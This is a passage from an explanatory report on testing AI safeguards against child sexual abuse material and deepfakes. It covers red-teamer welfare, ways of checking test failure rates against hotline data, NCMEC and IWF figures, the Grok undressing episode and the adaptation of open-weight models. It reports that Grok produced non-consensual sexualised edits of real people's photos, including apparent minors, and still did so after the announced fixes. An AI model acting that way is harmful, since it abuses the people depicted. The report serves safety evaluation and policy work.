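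Relying on lived experience puts an unfair burden on the people who have it. One red teamer told Zhang and colleagues that a team of only white men will miss some kinds of racist abuse, but asking colleagues from the targeted group to read that abuse repeatedly could harm them in the long run. The same is true of survivors of child sexual abuse. A developer can still use their knowledge by paying them to review scenarios and grading rules while other people read the model's outputs.

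*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* lists content warnings, breaks, a choice of topics and the right to opt out among the possible protections. The right to opt out is of little use to a contractor paid by the task, who loses money each time she uses it, so her pay should continue when she refuses a subject. Her counselling should continue after the contract ends, because Zhang and colleagues found that effects such as poor sleep and intrusive thoughts could persist long after exposure stopped.

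## Comparing test results with harm in the world

Child exploitation and election deception happen often enough, unlike AI-assisted pandemics, for a developer to check its test results against later events. The check is hard, though, because companies, hotlines and police forces keep the records of harm for their own purposes.

### From a test score to a prediction

A developer can turn a test score into a prediction by multiplying the failure rate by the number of similar requests it expects. For example, a hypothetical chatbot that fails on 0.1% of test requests and receives a million relevant requests a year should give about 1,000 harmful answers a year. The developer can compare that number with the failures its own monitoring finds, then with user complaints, and finally with reports to hotlines.

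If monitoring finds 400 harmful answers, either the model failed less often than the test predicted or monitoring missed the other 600. A second source of information can help to decide. Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A developer could treat monitoring and user reports as the two catches:

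total failures ≈ (found by monitoring × reported by users) ÷ found by both

If monitoring found 400 harmful answers, users reported 50, and 20 appeared in both sets, the estimated total would be 400 × 50 ÷ 20 = 1,000, the number predicted from the test. This method assumes the two sources are independent. If both mainly pick up the most blatant failures, they will overlap more than independent sources would, and the estimate will be too low.

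Every step from testing a model to receiving a hotline report can distort the comparison between test results and harm. Test requests may not resemble real ones, and the company may change the product after testing it. If a developer uses the same automated grader in testing and live monitoring, the results may agree only because the grader misses the same kinds of harmful answers in both. Reports can also miss harm, because offenders have no reason to report a model that gives them what they want, victims may never learn that images of them exist, and people whom a chatbot has manipulated may not realise it. Companies' reports on influence operations cover only the operations they detected.

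Hotline figures also change when reporting laws change. Online platforms sent NCMEC, the American hotline, 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to its *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC attributes the increase to the REPORT Act, which made such reports compulsory in 2024. A developer that saw only the two totals might conclude that the crime had become 12 times as common.

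### What the hotline figures count

NCMEC began tracking reports linked to generative AI in January 2023. Its published totals range from a few thousand to 1.5 million, mainly because they cover different periods and treat Amazon's reports differently.

| Period | AI-linked reports | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,700 | First year of tracking |
| January–June 2024 | 6,835 | Half a year; an earlier count gave just over 7,000 |
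| All of 2024 | 67,000 | Possibly some of Amazon's training-data reports |
| January–June 2025 | 440,419 | Mostly Amazon's training-data reports |
| All of 2025, first version | 1.5 million | 1.1 million reports from Amazon |
| All of 2025, revised | More than 400,000 | Leaves out those 1.1 million |

The figures of 7,000 and 67,000 for 2024 do not conflict, because the smaller one covers only the first half of the year. It comes from Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly*. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a "wake-up call"* (2025) gives a slightly lower count for the same months.

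The jump in 2025 came mostly from Amazon, which was scanning images and videos from the public web before training its models on them. An Amazon spokesperson said in NDTV Profit's *Amazon Found High Volume Of Child Sex Abuse Material* (2026), a republished Bloomberg investigation, that the company had deliberately set its scanner to flag too much and that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Staff later reviewed the 1,098,047 reports from these scans. According to Amazon's *CSAM transparency report 2025*, 99.6% were false alarms and only 4,376 were real abuse material. Amazon (2026) told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that it had retracted the rest.

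The scanner was more accurate than this suggests. Amazon says it scanned billions of items, so the scanner wrongly flagged at most about one in 900. As with illegal adaptors, when the material is rare, most alarms are false even if the false alarm rate is low.

NCMEC's reporting form made the misunderstanding worse because it had a single box marked "Generative AI". Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that companies ticked it for AI-made images, written requests, attempted uploads and files in training data. The New York Times had reported a flood of AI-generated abuse images based on a half-year total of reports, at least 78% of which came from Amazon. NCMEC replied to Pfefferkorn that it was modernising its systems, but that the quality of reports would still be limited by the information companies chose to provide.

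In all, companies scanning training data filed about 1.11 million of the 1.5 million reports. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* now leaves out Amazon's reports and divides the rest into these groups:

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000+ |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a written request | 30,000+ |
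| Users applying AI to an existing abuse file without a written request | 145,000+ |
| Abuse material that companies found in training data | 12,000+ |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ |
| AI involved, but not clear how | 200,000+ |

When NCMEC first published this breakdown in March 2026, the last figure was 133,000, which left about 70,000 reports unaccounted for. The revision accounts for them, but AI's role in about half of all the reports is still unknown.

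A developer could not check a safeguard test against these numbers. Even the smallest relevant group, the 7,000, combines people who generated abuse images with people who only possessed them. Some of the 175,000 reports in the next two rows may record a safeguard that worked, because a company that reports a blocked upload adds as much to the total as a company whose product makes the image. Companies also fail to identify many of the AI-generated files they send. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 files as AI-generated, while the companies had labelled about 11,000.

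Growth rates based on the totals are just as uncertain. IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026) takes its headline figure from Childlight, a research institute that compared the 4,700 reports of 2023 with the 400,000 of 2025. Childlight warned that changes in detection and reporting may explain part of the rise. The 2024 total of 67,000 may also need correcting. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports that year. If those carried the AI label and were as unreliable as the later ones, the total would fall by nearly half.

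The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British hotline, counts files that its analysts have examined and judged to show realistic abuse. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports 8,029 AI-generated images and videos for 2025, including 3,443 videos, up from 13 the year before. Analysts placed 65% of the AI videos in the most extreme category, compared with 43% of other illegal videos.

This count is much stricter than NCMEC's, but it depends on where the analysts look and does not measure how much material exists. Even so, the rise from 13 videos to 3,443 seems far too large for extra searching to explain, and it bears out the IWF's July 2024 warning that better tools would bring a rapid escalation. Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that still images are also increasing: the IWF assessed 6,310 illegal images in the first half of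 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in the whole of 2025.

### When a company finds more failures

Developers' own failure counts are just as easy to misread. A count means little without the number of attempts, as the Technology Coalition's example of 500 harmful outputs shows, and a rise may come from better testing. The failure rate can also mislead. It may be high because expert red teamers found a weakness and exploited it hundreds of times to learn how it works, or low because most of 10 million automated attempts were too clumsy to get past any safeguard. The coalition notes that manual red teaming is not generally meant to produce representative statistics.

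To find out whether the model or the test has changed, a developer can run both versions of the test on both versions of the model. The failure rates might look like this:

| Invented failure rates | Last year's test | This year's test |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 2% | 8% |
| This year's model | 1% | 5% |

The new model fails less often than the old one on both tests, but a company that published one figure a year would report that its failure rate had risen from 2% to 5% and would appear to have made its product more dangerous.

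The coalition also wants companies to distinguish harmful outputs that testers provoked from those that users encountered. Its members are technology companies, which benefit when the public interprets high failure counts charitably. But the coalition is right that a regulator who punishes every reported failure will encourage companies to look less hard for failures. It also advises that missing context limits what can be concluded from a result, which should apply to low failure counts as well as high ones.

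### Grok's image editing

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to undress people in photographs, and the victims included children. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes how users could reply to somebody's photo with a request, and Grok would post a sexualised version in the same thread, where anyone could see it.

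Estimates of the rate of non-consensual sexualised images differ by a factor of more than 100. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, estimated roughly one a minute in a December analysis quoted in CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite analyses that put the peak at more than 6,700 an hour.

The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week after Christmas. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026), the group found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, and people who appeared to be 18 or younger in 2%. The ages are an AI model's estimates, and some of those people may have been adults, so the 2% is not a count of illegal images. But a small percentage can still mean many victims. If 2% of 6,700 images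 an hour showed children, Grok would have produced 134 such images every hour.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the European Union opened proceedings, and California's attorney general began an investigation of xAI. In mid-January, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Storey writes in *Ofcom welcomes Grok changes but confirms investigation into Musk's AI will continue* that X also blocked users from generating such pictures from scratch, but only where they are illegal.

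Little is publicly known about what xAI or X tested before the Grok deepfakes appeared. One of the questions Ofcom set out to answer was whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service, as British law requires (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). If X did not, the episode is weak evidence about the quality of existing tests, because the company may not have used them.

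An ordinary safeguard test would very probably have shown that Grok undressed adults in photographs. The law limits testing for child abuse images, but employees can still upload pictures of themselves and ask Grok to change their clothes. If Grok complied with only half of such requests, the chance of ten refusals in a row would be about one in 1,000. The testers could then have used the result as a proxy for the risk to children. If a product undresses adults and also edits photographs of children, its main remaining safeguard is its ability to recognise a child.

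Several other standard tests would have missed this harm. Text benchmarks do not cover image editing, and a capability threshold would not have helped because other software could already undress people in photographs. A grader looking for nudity would have passed a picture of somebody in a bikini. Testers who examined only the model would not have seen how the reply feature delivered the image to the victim and her followers.

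A test also does little good if the company considers the result acceptable. According to Techdirt, Musk asked Grok during the episode to put his own head on a picture of a man in a bikini and called the result "perfect". That picture wronged nobody else, but his reaction suggests that the company's owner saw the feature as entertainment.

A gradual release might have limited the damage even without good tests. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* include releasing in phases when risks are unknown and monitoring for abuse before a broad launch. If X had first offered the feature to 1% of its users, the same behaviour would have produced about 67 images an hour at the peak. Staff could have noticed that within a day and switched the feature off.

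The investigations are still going on. Ofcom (2026) published an update in mid-October, and The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that the inquiry has entered its decision phase and that Grok still made sexualised images when prompted, even when told that the person had not consented. This is a good reason to repeat a test after a company announces a fix. If Ofcom finds a breach, it must issue a provisional decision and let X respond before imposing a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue.

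xAI also faces lawsuits from people whose pictures Grok altered, and has itself sued a user. Techdirt reports that police have arrested several people for using Grok to make abuse material, in some cases after X reported them to NCMEC. In those cases monitoring, hotline and police worked together as intended. xAI's own reports were less useful. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* names xAI among 12 companies whose reports mostly lacked enough information to show where the offence took place, though it says that xAI's reporting improved in early 2026.

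### Models that anyone can download

X could restrict Grok within weeks because the model runs on computers that its owner controls. The developer of an open-weight model cannot restrict the copies that people download and alter, as Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) point out in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*.

A model may pass every test before release and still be adapted into a much more harmful one. In December 2025, Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) analysts found 202 custom models on one dark-web forum, including some that imitated known victims of abuse. A developer's test of the original model would not have covered any of the custom models.

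Test results also can't be reliably compared with later harm when people run a model on their own computers. Nobody can count their attempts to misuse it, and no company monitors or reports the outputs. The files often contain no information about the model that produced them, so a hotline can see that the total is rising without knowing which release contributed to it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Thorn address this stage in a joint protocol, *Recommended Practice for AI-G CSEA Prevention*. Thorn (2025) announced it on 17 December 2025, about a week before the Grok images began to spread widely. The protocol builds on Thorn's Safety by Design principles and covers training, deployment, hosting and moderation.

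According to AISI, the protocol asks developers to reduce the risk that people can prompt or adapt their models to make abuse material. It suggests that hosting platforms monitor for misuse, control access to models and have a process for responding to problems. It also lists unsolved problems, including how to detect abuse material reliably in training data. Amazon's million false alarms are an example of this detection problem.

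Hosting platforms are important because they are often the last organisations to see an open-weight model before it reaches private computers. They know how many people download it and which adaptors users upload for it. A platform could use this information to calculate a rough outcome measure for each model:

misuse rate = confirmed abusive adaptors ÷ all adaptors uploaded for the model

If one model had a much higher rate than others of similar popularity, its developer would have reason to doubt its tests. The measure would miss adaptors that offenders exchange privately, and a platform that searched more thoroughly would appear to host worse models. The measure would still give developers some evidence from after release, which most of them now lack.

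The protocol is voluntary. When an MP asked in January 2026 whether the government would make it mandatory, the minister Kanishka Narayan made no commitment, according to Parallel Parliament. He said OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed up to the principles of earlier versions. These companies run most of the models they offer on their own computers, where they can already monitor use. The protocol would make more difference at the sites that host open-weight models and adaptors, but the sites with the weakest controls are probably the least likely to adopt it unless the law requires them to.
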